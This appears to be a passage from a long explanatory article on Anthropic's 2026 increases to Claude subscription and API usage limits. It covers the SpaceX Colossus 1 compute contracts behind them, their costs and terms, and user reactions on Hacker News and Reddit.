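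|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 → 500,000 | 16.7 | 8,000 → 80,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 450,000 → 2,000,000 | 4.4 | 90,000 → 200,000 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 800,000 → 5,000,000 | 6.3 | 160,000 → 400,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 → 10,000,000 | 5 | 400,000 → 800,000 | 2 |

Schoon reported that Tier 1 limits rose by 1,500% for input and 900% for output. The output figure is exact and means the new limit is ten times the old one. The input figure is rounded down from 1,567%. Both figures apply only to the lowest tier. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* said Anthropic was raising the Opus limits by more than an order of magnitude and gave Tier 1 input as its example, but no other tier's limits rose by nearly that much. For the largest customers on standard terms, the input limit rose to five times its old level and the output limit doubled.

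The old Tier 1 limit of 30,000 input tokens per minute made some kinds of work impossible. An agent that has read a few source files can easily send a request of 50,000 tokens, which Tier 1 could never accept because the allowance didn't refill past 30,000. The new limit allows ten such requests a minute. Ten replies of 8,000 tokens each would use all of the new output limit of 80,000, but most replies from an agent are far shorter.

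Caching changes these numbers because input read from the cache doesn't count toward the limit. If 45,000 of the 50,000 tokens are already cached, each request counts as 5,000 tokens. The old limit allowed six such requests a minute, and the new one allows 100 if the separate cap on the number of requests permits it. A Tier 1 customer could therefore run an agent on Opus before 6 May, but only by building up the conversation in small pieces and keeping it cached.

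Large customers depend on caching even more. At the conference, GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that his company aims to get more than 94% of its input from the cache and that a drop to 70% usually means a bug (InfoQ, *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve*, 2026). At 94%, only 6 of every 100 input tokens count towards the limit, so a Tier 4 organization could process about 167 million input tokens a minute under the new cap of 10 million. At 70% it could process only 33 million, so such a bug would remove as much capacity as the Tier 4 increase added.

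Anthropic raised input token limits much more than output limits. Tiers 2 to 4 had allowed five input tokens for every output token before May, and afterwards allowed between 10 and 12.5. This suits agents, which mostly read, and Anthropic, because output costs it more. At Tier 4, the output limit grew proportionally no more than subscribers' five-hour limit, which doubled.

Unlike higher limits on a flat-price plan, higher API limits also bring in money. Opus was the obvious model to start with. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said at the conference that Opus accounted for somewhat more than 20% of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI gateway but more than 70% of the spending, according to InfoQ. If other companies' customers behave similarly, limiting Opus costs Anthropic more revenue than limiting a smaller model.

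### The API limits since June

For about seven weeks after the announcement, customers could send more to Opus than to Anthropic's cheaper models, Sonnet and Haiku. On 26 June, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic raised the limits for Sonnet and Haiku to match those for Opus at every tier and merged the four numbered tiers into Start, Build and Scale. Most organizations moved to a higher tier, and none received lower limits.

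The current Opus input limits for Start, Build and Scale are the same as those Tiers 2, 3 and 4 received in May. The output limits are 2 to 2.5 times what those tiers received, which restores the old five-to-one ratio of input to output. The table shows the limits for the lowest and highest standard tiers through the year.

| Opus tokens per minute | Before 6 May | From 6 May | 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
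| Lowest tier (Tier 1, now Start), input | 30,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Lowest tier, output | 8,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Highest tier (Tier 4, now Scale), input | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Highest tier, output | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |

An organization that went from Tier 1 to Start can now send Opus 67 times as much input as in early May and receive 50 times as much output. One that went from Tier 4 to Scale can send and receive five times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain at the lowest tier, because some new customers now begin below Start, in the Evaluation tier.

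At Start, the cap is 4,000 requests a minute for Opus 5.5 and 1,000 for Opus 5 and the older Opus 4 models. Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 have separate allowances, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 share a third, so software that uses several generations can send more in total. Fable has tighter limits, with 500,000 input tokens a minute at Start, the same as Tier 1 got for Opus in May.

A customer can't always use the full limit straight away, because Anthropic's acceleration limits reject requests when an organization's traffic rises sharply. Anthropic advises customers to increase their use gradually. It describes the published figures as maximums and does not guarantee that capacity will be available.

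The higher rate limits let a program do a lot of work in a short burst, but a customer that kept up that pace, especially a small one, would reach its monthly spending cap long before the month ended. Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, an organization on the Start tier that used its full limits without caching would spend $10 a minute on input and another $10 on output, reaching the tier's $500 monthly cap in 25 minutes. Even on the Scale tier, where the cap is $200,000, continuous use at the full limits would last only about 33 hours.

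## The Colossus 1 capacity behind the higher limits

To serve the extra use at busy hours, Anthropic turned to Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, built for its Grok models. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk also runs. Anthropic says the site has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, roughly twice what an Nvidia H100 chip draws by itself. The rest runs the servers, the network and the cooling.

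### The chips and the work they suit

Colossus 1 has a mix of GPUs. *SpaceX*, a newsletter article by robonomics, assumes 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. The H100 dates from 2022. The H200 is essentially the same processor with more memory, and that memory is about 40% faster. The GB200 belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. These counts are assumptions, but they add up to roughly the number Anthropic announced.

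A mixture of chip types is awkward for training a large model. Thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results after every step, so all of them wait for the slowest chip and the slowest connection. A mixture is much less of a problem for answering requests, because the operator loads a complete copy of the model onto each small group of chips, and each group serves its own users. A group of H100s may answer more slowly than a group of GB200s, but it doesn't delay them.

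Older chips are also less disadvantaged at this kind of work than their age suggests. A chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each token of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. This favors the H200 in particular.

### Why SpaceX had it to spare

Musk explained that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus II, a newer site. This is consistent with SpaceX's share prospectus, the document a company files before it sells stock to the public. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX wrote that its next model, Grok 5, was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". SpaceX also presented the rental as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

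Bloomberg gave a less flattering account in June, which Constantin (2026) relays in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. According to that account, SpaceX ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment and mixed generations of chips made the problem worse. SpaceX's newer facilities use only Blackwell chips. Constantin concludes that SpaceX had no real surplus and rented out Colossus 1 because it could not make the site work for Grok.

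Both accounts can be true, since a company that struggles to train across several sites has a good reason to move its training to the newest one, leaving the old one idle. But if Bloomberg is right, SpaceX has little use for Colossus 1 in its own training, so it is less likely to want the site back. The problems with training across sites wouldn't have put Anthropic off, at least if it wanted the chips for answering requests, which doesn't require linking Memphis to anywhere else.

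### The contract

Anthropic did not give a price when it announced the deal. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed it two weeks later, on 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. Either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total in its title and called the deal "expanded".

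The deal had grown since 6 May. The contracts in the prospectus covered Colossus II as well as Colossus 1, and a revised version put the total at about 325,000 GPUs. If Colossus 1 supplied all of its chips, roughly 100,000 of the total came from Colossus II.

Spread over all 325,000 GPUs, the $1.25 billion monthly fee comes to about $3,850 per GPU, or a little over $5 an hour. Dividing the fee by Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs alone gives about $5,700 a month, which overstates the average by almost half. The $3,850 figure averages old and new chips, and the fee also pays for processors, storage and networking. SpaceX did not publish a separate price for Colossus 1.

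The final prospectus of 12 June added that either side could give notice only after the first three months, according to wording quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which explains why Musk described the arrangement on X on 28 May as a 180-day lease. Both "through May 2029" and "180 days" were accurate, but they would have given customers very different ideas of how long the capacity would last.

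### Did the deal make the increases possible?

Anthropic attributed the higher limits to the SpaceX agreement "along with our other recent compute deals", and wrote that Colossus 1 would "directly improve capacity" for Pro and Max subscribers.

The deal was big enough to support higher limits. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter, or $1.1 billion a month, so SpaceX's full monthly fee was more than Anthropic had been spending on all its computing at the start of the year. Anthropic's capacity probably did not double, since short-term rental costs more per chip. But if demand was about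 70% above the most Anthropic had planned for, the added capacity would have closed much of the gap.

The limits rose on 6 May, when Anthropic was still expecting the chips "within the month". The contracts do not show how many were running by then. The reduced fee in May and June shows that SpaceX had not handed over all the capacity, but the missing part could have been at Colossus II.

So some of the capacity for the first few weeks may have come from elsewhere. Anthropic listed four other deals on 6 May:

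| Partner | What Anthropic announced | Start date given | Could it have helped by 6 May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026 | Possibly, if some came early |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 | No |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | None | Possibly |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion investment in US infrastructure | None | Unclear |

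The largest of these deals could not have helped anyone in May. A gigawatt is more than three times the power of Colossus 1, so even a fraction of Amazon's share would have been useful if it came early, but Anthropic did not say whether any had arrived. Azure is the other possible source of capacity in May. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, so that partnership was about six months old. The SpaceX deal was the only one on the list with a date in May.

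It is also hard to tie any one group of customers to any one data center. In its October prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic says it manages its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Memphis could handle Pro and Max requests, which would free chips elsewhere for API customers or research, or it could handle API requests, which would free the chips they used before for subscribers. Subscribers benefit in either case, so the promise to improve their capacity "directly" is plausible but nearly impossible to check.

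Subscriptions alone could hardly have paid for the new capacity, either. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from customers who pay for what they use. Everything else, including subscriptions, brought in roughly $3.2 billion, while six months of SpaceX's full fee costs $7.5 billion. Subscription revenue has presumably grown since, but Anthropic must have expected API customers to use much of the capacity or at least help pay for it.

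More efficient use of existing chips probably contributed too. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, while its computing expenses rose only about 64%. Part of this gap may reflect a shift toward customers who pay by the token, or a smaller share of chips used for research, so it isn't an exact measure of efficiency. But new hardware cannot have been the only reason Anthropic could serve so many more customers.

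### Raising limits before the chips arrive

Anthropic does not set aside chips for every subscriber to reach the usage limit, so doubling the limit raises the load by much less than 100%. Suppose subscribers who reach the five-hour limit account for 30% of all computing at busy hours, and the new limit leads them to use 50% more. The total load then rises by 15%. These percentages are invented, but the real increase must also have been well below 100%, because many subscribers never reached the old limit and the weekly limit still applied.

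Anthropic could have covered an increase of about that size for a few weeks by postponing research jobs or accepting slower answers, and it knew roughly when the new capacity would arrive. If SpaceX had been late, Anthropic could also have withdrawn the increase, since it reserves the right to change subscribers' limits.

Each additional week of tight limits in May would also have given dissatisfied subscribers more time to try OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Too much capacity reduces their margins, and too little sends customers to a competitor. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* thinks companies in this position would rather ration use than raise prices, so that everyone still gets some access. If Anthropic uses limits to balance demand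 against a fixed number of chips, it makes sense to loosen them as soon as it is confident of getting more chips.

Most likely, Anthropic had just enough spare capacity on 6 May to cover the first weeks and would not have promised an open-ended increase without the SpaceX contract. Later figures support the view that the chips did arrive. SpaceX reported that one customer, "Customer B", supplied 19.5% of its second-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg has since identified that customer as Anthropic. The order of the increases is also consistent with this, since Anthropic left the weekly limit unchanged on 6 May and raised it a week later, when more of the hardware may have been running.

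Anthropic had been losing goodwill over the peak-hours reduction since March but had not found the capacity to end it before the deal, which suggests that the new capacity did help raise the limits. Some skepticism about how Anthropic presented this is still reasonable, because announcing a popular change together with the contract gave the contract a good reception, and Anthropic might have loosened the limits in May anyway to stop losing customers.

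### What the October prospectus added

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes several agreements that the two companies signed and amended between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion in total. 凤凰网 reported that a draft Reuters saw in late September had put the maximum at $84.5 billion. The table uses Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the filings.

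| SpaceX agreements | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Planned end | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest possible end | Early November 2026 | About April and late May 2027 |

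Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of this capacity in December. The new total of $120.5 billion covers far more than the Colossus 1 chips announced in May, so it is not the price of the May increases. The additional capacity shows that the first contract did not satisfy demand for long.

Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had previously sought more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply, and warned investors that its contracts do not guarantee delivery when it wants it, Franzen reports. The disclosure about cloud providers supports what Anthropic executives said in the spring, when they blamed the tight limits on a lack of chips, and suggests that money was not the only obstacle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all need chips for their own AI products, and Forlini notes Anthropic's warning that they could put those needs first. A data center that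 SpaceX was not using was therefore unusually attractive, even at a high price.

The price was high. In the second quarter Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing against revenue of $11.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about 72 cents in the first quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that the figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing against $17.0 billion of revenue.

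Anthropic explained the change in an amended prospectus on 2 November. About $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments, which the company said cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company named the short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

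Anthropic did not say which company supplied the short-term capacity, but a SpaceX client listed as Customer B paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same quarter, nearly the same amount. If Bloomberg has identified the customer correctly, most or all of the expensive computing was probably SpaceX's. This means that Anthropic was paying a premium for computing power it could get quickly, but the higher subscriber limits did not necessarily cause the loss, since the same chips also serve API customers and may be used for research.

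### How secure the capacity is

Musk wrote on 28 May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short commitment. Four days later, SpaceX had to explain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, why it had not filed the contracts themselves. It said its business did not substantially depend on them. If the agreements ended, it wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

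SpaceX had other customers. In *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, Constantin (2026) reported in June that the startup Reflection AI would pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. That is less than an eighth of Anthropic's original fee, and SpaceX has since come to rely on Anthropic much more. Customer B supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX would have to find customers for hundreds of thousands of GPUs to replace that income.

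SpaceX also needs the Colossus 1 chips less than it might seem. Musk plans to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus II by the end of 2026. If he succeeds, SpaceX can train its own models there, and Colossus 1 will remain the awkward older site that Bloomberg described. However, SpaceX could immediately use the chips Anthropic rents at Colossus II for Grok.

Neither side can use the 90-day clause until the notice periods open in 2027. After that, the SpaceX capacity is less secure than most of what Anthropic has bought. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, mostly under contracts it could not cancel. But those contracts bind Anthropic to pay, and some of the suppliers still need funding, buildings or permits.

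Anthropic may be the party that ends the deal. It is arranging its own long-term capacity through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and run data centers and Anthropic leases the chips. It told investors that this would let it replace short-term computing with cheaper capacity. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would end its SpaceX contracts first, because they are the most expensive per month and the easiest to end.

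The replacements may not be ready. By November Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. About $213.8 billion of that either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only 2% of this part by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic could lose capacity months before most of those projects were running.

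Musk has suggested that some of them may never run. On 25 October he wrote on X that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue, and predicted that many smaller cloud providers would fail. He sells a competing service, so he has an interest in saying so. But Anthropic similarly warned in its amended prospectus that suppliers who cannot borrow may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. If that happens, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer, and SpaceX will have more power to set the price.

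## How users received the changes in May 2026

The Hacker News thread on Anthropic's announcement had 171 points and 109 comments about an hour after it was posted on 6 May, according to a copy on the reader site frontpage. The largest Reddit thread, in the Claude Code community, reached a score of 1,183 with 452 comments, according to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. The wiki also lists three smaller threads from 7 May about Amodei's 80-fold growth figure (335 points), Colossus 1 (228) and whether EU consumer law requires Anthropic to disclose Pro's limits (139).

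People who post in these threads are mostly heavy users, so their comments don't measure what subscribers in general thought. Anthropic's estimates cover more people but are older. In the 2025 announcement that Willison quoted, it estimated that the weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. It later estimated that the peak-hours reduction would affect about 7% of users, not counting those who were already reaching session limits. Neither figure shows how many people the limits restricted in May, but most subscribers probably noticed little change.

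### Longer sessions

The first reaction in the main Reddit thread was relief, as Flowhat's *Anthropic's SpaceX Compute Deal* (2026) reported three days later. Several users wrote that they had been waiting for limits high enough to keep Claude Code running during real work. Reaching a limit is more disruptive with a coding agent than with a chatbot, because an agent that stops partway through changing many files leaves the programmer with a half-finished job.

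On Hacker News, a commenter called adriand described how they would write a plan for Claude, find that the old five-hour limit didn't reset until 6 p.m., and set a reminder to start the work after dinner. They often reached that limit but rarely used their whole weekly allowance. Another commenter, headcanon, regularly used up full sessions but struggled to use more than half of the weekly allowance. Both gained a lot from the change, and someone in headcanon's position could now do up to twice as much work for the same price.

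The owner of RAXXO Studios, a one-person business, made a similar point in *Claude's Big May*, a post on a developer blog. The post describes planning whole working days around the limits, then no longer checking the usage meter in May.

Cosci, in *News for Claude Pro (an up) Users*, thought the end of the peak-hours reduction mattered more to most people than the doubling. She wrote, without giving a source, that a task using 20% of a session at quiet times might have used 35–40% at busy ones, or 1.75 to 2 times as much. Even if she is right, ending the reduction raised the busy-hour allowance by no more than the doubling did, and the doubling also applied during the rest of the day.

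Developers who pay by the token also had reason to be pleased, because the Tier 1 limit for Opus rose from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. jc-aiwiki, drawing on a YouTube video by Nate Herk, advised them to retry Opus agents they had abandoned because of the rate limits. Five agents that each read 50,000 tokens need 250,000 in total, which fits within the new limit. The wiki's claim that the increase made Opus's million-token context practical at Tier 1 is only partly true, because a request of that length is twice the limit, so at least half of it has to come from the cache.

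### The unchanged weekly limit

The main objection, which concerned the weekly limit, also came up within the first hour. A Hacker News commenter, cbg0, noted that Anthropic had not mentioned this limit and asked whether maximum usage was unchanged. Another, minimaxir, who had canceled because of shrinking sessions, calculated that the weekly limit would now allow four full sessions instead of eight and saw no reason to resubscribe. A third, mirzap, called the change "merely a marketing stunt" unless the weekly limit doubled too, because people would reach it in three days instead of five.

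They were right that the maximum weekly usage had not changed. But the prediction about running out sooner applies only to people whom the five-hour limit had been slowing down, and they will have done just as much work by the time they run out. By their own account, mirzap almost never reached that limit and used up the weekly allowance in about five days. A higher five-hour limit doesn't make such a person use tokens any faster, so they would still run out after about five days.

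Which limit people complained about probably depended on their plan, and one commenter remarked that the discussion would be more meaningful if everyone named theirs. Two users on the $200 plan, mirzap and novaleaf, ran out of weekly usage in four or five days but had little trouble with the session limit. Another, replygirl, had used up a Max 20x weekly allowance by the fourth day while working 60 hours. Three people are too few to generalize from, but their experience fits the estimate PiunikaWeb reported in March that the peak-hours reduction would affect only about 2% of Max 20x subscribers. Most people on that plan rarely reached the session limit, so doubling it did little for them.

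Some people on cheaper plans had the same problem. In a Slashdot discussion of the Ars Technica report, a Pro subscriber who had reached a weekly limit wrote that they had seen no change, and that it was "not really a big deal" if that limit stayed the same.

Subscribers who already used their whole allowance every week gained the least, even though Anthropic had presented the three changes as an improvement for "our most dedicated customers".

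### Users' own measurements

The most careful measurement of the relationship between the five-hour and weekly limits predates the increase. Alex Dobrushskiy runs a program that assigns programming tasks to Claude Code agents and records Anthropic's usage percentages about once a minute. In *Claude Max $100 vs $200*, he used about 3,600 of these readings from 22 February to 1 March, when he switched from Max 5x to Max 20x. He added up every rise in the five-hour percentage and compared the total with the rise in the weekly percentage.

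In his longest run on Max 5x, he used the equivalent of 9.76 full sessions while the weekly meter reached 80%, so one full session took about 8.2% of the weekly limit. On Max 20x, it took about 15.1%. The last row of the table shows how his results would change if the session limit doubled and the weekly limit stayed the same.

| | Max 5x | Max 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weekly limit used by one full session | 8.2% | 15.1% |
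| Full sessions per week, as measured | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Full sessions per week after doubling, calculated | 6.1 | 3.3 |

The objection to the unchanged weekly limit was much stronger for people on Max 20x, the most expensive plan. For a developer who always has more work to do and uses one full session every weekday, doubling the session limit raises weekly use on Max 5x from 41% of the allowance to 82%, so the developer gets twice as much done. On Max 20x, the old sessions already took 76%. The doubled sessions use up the allowance on the fourth day, so the developer gets only about a third more done.

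Dobrushskiy's method has the advantage of not requiring the number of tokens in either limit, because it compares two percentages from the same source. The Max 5x result is also fairly reliable, since a second, shorter run gave 8.9%. The Max 20x result is weaker because it covers less than two days, during which he never used more than 47% of a session. About 95% of his work was on Opus, and Anthropic may have changed either limit between March and May. He also concluded that the weekly limit on Max 20x was about 2.1 times that on Max 5x, but he assumed that the Max 20x session limit was four times as large, as the plan names suggest.

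One user, Mike AI Consultant, concluded in *This is the moment to push hard on Claude* that his weekly limit had risen too, to about nine times its previous size. His weekly meter had fallen from 47% to 5% when the app refreshed, although he had not used Claude in between, and he divided the first number by the second.

A reset is a much better explanation than a ninefold increase. On 6 May, a Hacker News user reported that their weekly usage had just dropped from 53% to 0%, whereas a ninefold increase would have left it at about 6%. Others wrote that only some accounts had received a reset, and one person with two heavily used Max 20x accounts had not. A reset doesn't explain why Mike's meter showed 5% instead of zero, but the meter may not yet have counted some of his recent usage.

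He could have tested his theory with a single session. By Dobrushskiy's figures, one full session after the doubling should use about 16% of the weekly limit on Max 5x, or 30% on Max 20x. If the weekly limit were nine times as large, a session would use only 2–3%.

Comparisons became harder as the month went on, because Anthropic raised the weekly limit for Claude Code on 13 May and reset both limits for everyone on 15 May. A user who compared their meter in late April with the same meter in late May would have seen the combined effects of several changes. Tools that count tokens can also miss some usage. One such tool is ccmeter. According to its description on PyPI, the site that distributes Python software, chat and Cowork draw on the same limits as Claude Code but do not appear in the log files ccmeter reads, so it gives the cleanest results for people who use little besides Claude Code.

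### Doubts about what the doubling restored

Other users suspected that Anthropic was only giving back what it had taken. On Hacker News, stavros complained that Anthropic keeps lowering, "unilaterally and in secret", the number of tokens a subscription buys. Another commenter, y42, had subscribed to Pro during an earlier offer of extra usage and enjoyed it for a couple of weeks before growing frustrated with the limits. A third expected Anthropic to reduce the limits again without telling anyone. Flowhat found the same distrust on Reddit, where people mentioned the March promotion and the reduction that followed it.

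Anthropic does not publish the size of a session in tokens, so nobody outside the company can fully check the suspicion that doubled sessions were no bigger than the original ones. But because the peak-hours reduction was over, that would be true only if Anthropic had also secretly halved the basic allowance. In January, users who studied their logs claimed reductions of tens of percent, which Anthropic denied. Even if the allowance had shrunk by 40%, doubling it would have left it 20% above the original.

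The suspicion is more plausible for the weekly limit, which Anthropic did not raise on 6 May. Newer models also use more tokens for the same task. If a task takes 50% more tokens than it did at the start of the year, a doubled session limit covers only a third more tasks, and an unchanged weekly limit covers a third fewer. A subscriber could see that drop as a secret cut even if Anthropic had never changed the weekly limit.

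stavros also wrote that working at busy hours had used up the weekly allowance faster. In March, Anthropic had said that weekly limits would stay the same, which doesn't quite rule this out, because a limit can stay the same while each token counts for more. If stavros was right, ending the reduction gave people who work in the mornings more usage per week as well as per session. But Anthropic had described the reduction as a shift in usage within the week, which suggests that the weekly count was not affected.

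Some users were more concerned about speed, quality or transparency than the size of the limits. One reported waiting more than five minutes for each answer, even to simple requests, and hoped the new chips would help. Another asked why limits should matter if Anthropic was serving a "dumbed down model". A Slashdot commenter called the company opaque and thought its competitors might not be much better but at least seemed more transparent. Flowhat was more moderate, concluding that more GPUs would help but that subscribers also needed to know how much work their plan could support.

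### Renting from Musk

Much of the Hacker News thread was about SpaceX. In one popular Reddit thread, users pointed out that the GPUs came from Musk, who had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier. Musk now wrote that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and that "no one set off my evil detector". Some commenters enjoyed the reversal, but others had serious objections.

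Some users objected on environmental grounds to the gas turbines that supply electricity to Colossus. One Hacker News user, quinncom, already refused to use xAI's models because of the turbines' pollution and wrote that they would now have to avoid Claude too. Another pointed to the nearby communities that have to live with the pollution. Others replied that the whole economy runs on fossil fuels and that a boycott would achieve nothing. The data center existed before the deal, but chips draw far more power in use than when idle, so people who object to the turbines have a reason to object to the rental.

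Other commenters objected to Musk's politics and did not want Anthropic to give him money. Another user replied that Musk had sped up the development of electric cars and spaceflight by a decade.

Users also worried about depending on a competitor. Some feared that SpaceX could see their data or copy Claude's model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Flowhat warned against repeating this as a technical fact, and the commenters offered no evidence for it. The fear that Musk would gain power over Anthropic was better founded, because SpaceX could end the contract with 90 days' notice.

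Anthropic had also expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit with SpaceX. This capacity played no part in the May limit increases. Commenters doubted that orbital data centers could be economical, since they can lose heat only through large radiators. Several suspected that Anthropic had mentioned the idea to please Musk, because expressing interest committed it to almost nothing.

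### Codex and open models

OpenAI had used Anthropic's shortage in March to promote Codex, but the clearest comparison in the Hacker News thread does not favor Codex. The commenter replygirl, who had used up the Max 20x allowance, had also used up a comparable Codex plan on a personal project by the third day of the plan's week. This shows that a very heavy user can run out on both, but not which company offers more, because the work was different.

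Several users who were leaving Claude or considering it were moving to models they could run themselves or rent cheaply. One Pro subscriber, skeledrew, was already switching to a Qwen model on their own computer and had expected to cancel that month, but decided to wait and see how the new limits worked. A Slashdot user had switched to local models and spent about $20 a month on cloud models to plan and check the results.

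For hobby projects, dw_arthur had replaced Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost them about $1 for a full day of use. DeepSeek was offering a 75% discount at the time, so at full price the same use would cost about $4 a day, or $120 for a month of daily work, which is more than Max 5x. For someone who works only a few days a month, DeepSeek would still be cheaper than Pro and would have no session limit.

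### Anthropic's response

On 6 May, Anthropic's Boris Cherny announced the "two big changes" for subscribers in a Threads post. The post, as Cosci quotes it, does not mention the weekly limit. A week later, Anthropic responded to complaints about the weekly limit by raising it 50% for Claude Code. By Dobrushskiy's figures, this would bring the weekly allowance to about nine full sessions on Max 5x and five on Max 20x. Anthropic may have planned the increase before anyone complained, since on 6 May it was still expecting more chips from Colossus 1.

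On Friday 15 May, Anthropic's ClaudeDevs account announced that it had reset everyone's five-hour and weekly limits. RAXXO Studios used the new allowance to draft two articles and rebuild a web page, and took the reset as a sign that Anthropic was no longer short of computing power. A single Friday reset is weak evidence of that, because many office workers stop for the weekend and would use less of the extra allowance. Some users also benefited much more than others. Someone who had just run out, with most of a week left to wait, got almost a full week's allowance, while someone whose limit was about to reset anyway got very little.

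*This week in Claude* (2026), a Claude Marketplaces digest dated 18 May, said the higher weekly limit came "with a twist". From 15 June, Anthropic planned to stop applying the ordinary subscription limits to programmatic use, in which scripts or other software start Claude rather than a person doing so. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for it, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. The digest estimated that some heavy users could get as little as a twentieth of the programmatic use for the same price. The change would mainly hurt people who ran large numbers of agents automatically, and many of them had also gained the least on 6 May.

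## The temporary weekly increase, May to September 2026

On 13 May, a week after doubling the five-hour limit, Anthropic raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50%. The increase was due to end on 13 July, but Anthropic extended it four times, then replaced it on 14 September with a permanent increase of 25%. The new limit was higher than in early May but lower than in August, and many subscribers objected that Anthropic had announced it as a raise.

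### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* covered the same plans as the five-hour doubling: Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise. The increase applied automatically to Claude Code in the terminal, code editors, the desktop app and the browser. The five-hour limit and the limits for chat and Cowork stayed the same. Anthropic gave no reason for the offer.

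It also did not explain how Claude Code could have a higher weekly limit when Claude Code and chat share an allowance. One way would be to count each unit of Claude Code use as two-thirds of a unit. A subscriber with 100 units a week who used 40 on chat could then do 90 units of work in Claude Code with the other 60. Whatever the method, people who used only chat gained nothing.

The increase mainly helped the people who had complained on 6 May. In the hypothetical plan with 20 units per session and 100 per week, five full sessions used up the weekly allowance. With 150 units per week, the allowance lasted for seven and a half sessions.

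### Four extensions

In a post of 12 July, Willison (2026) quoted the first extension, to 19 July. Anthropic made the second on 18 July, when it changed the date on its help page to 19 August. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes the third. The fourth was part of the announcement of 29 August, which Reece (2026) reproduces in full.

| Date of announcement | End date | What else Anthropic announced |
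|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 13 July | – |
| 12 July | 19 July | A week more of the Fable 5 model on all paid plans |
| 18 July | 19 August | – |
| 18 August | 31 August | It hoped to make the increase permanent, but capacity might be tight |
| 29 August | 13 September | A permanent 25% increase from 14 September |

Published counts of the extensions differ. Vonk calls the 18 August extension the fourth, though by his own dates it was the third. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) lists four end dates but leaves out 19 August.

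Anthropic announced each of the first three extensions a day before the offer was due to end. A team planning its work for late July therefore didn't know until 18 July whether it would have 150 units a week or 100. On 29 August, Anthropic gave 16 days' notice of the reduction, much more than it had given for any of the extensions.

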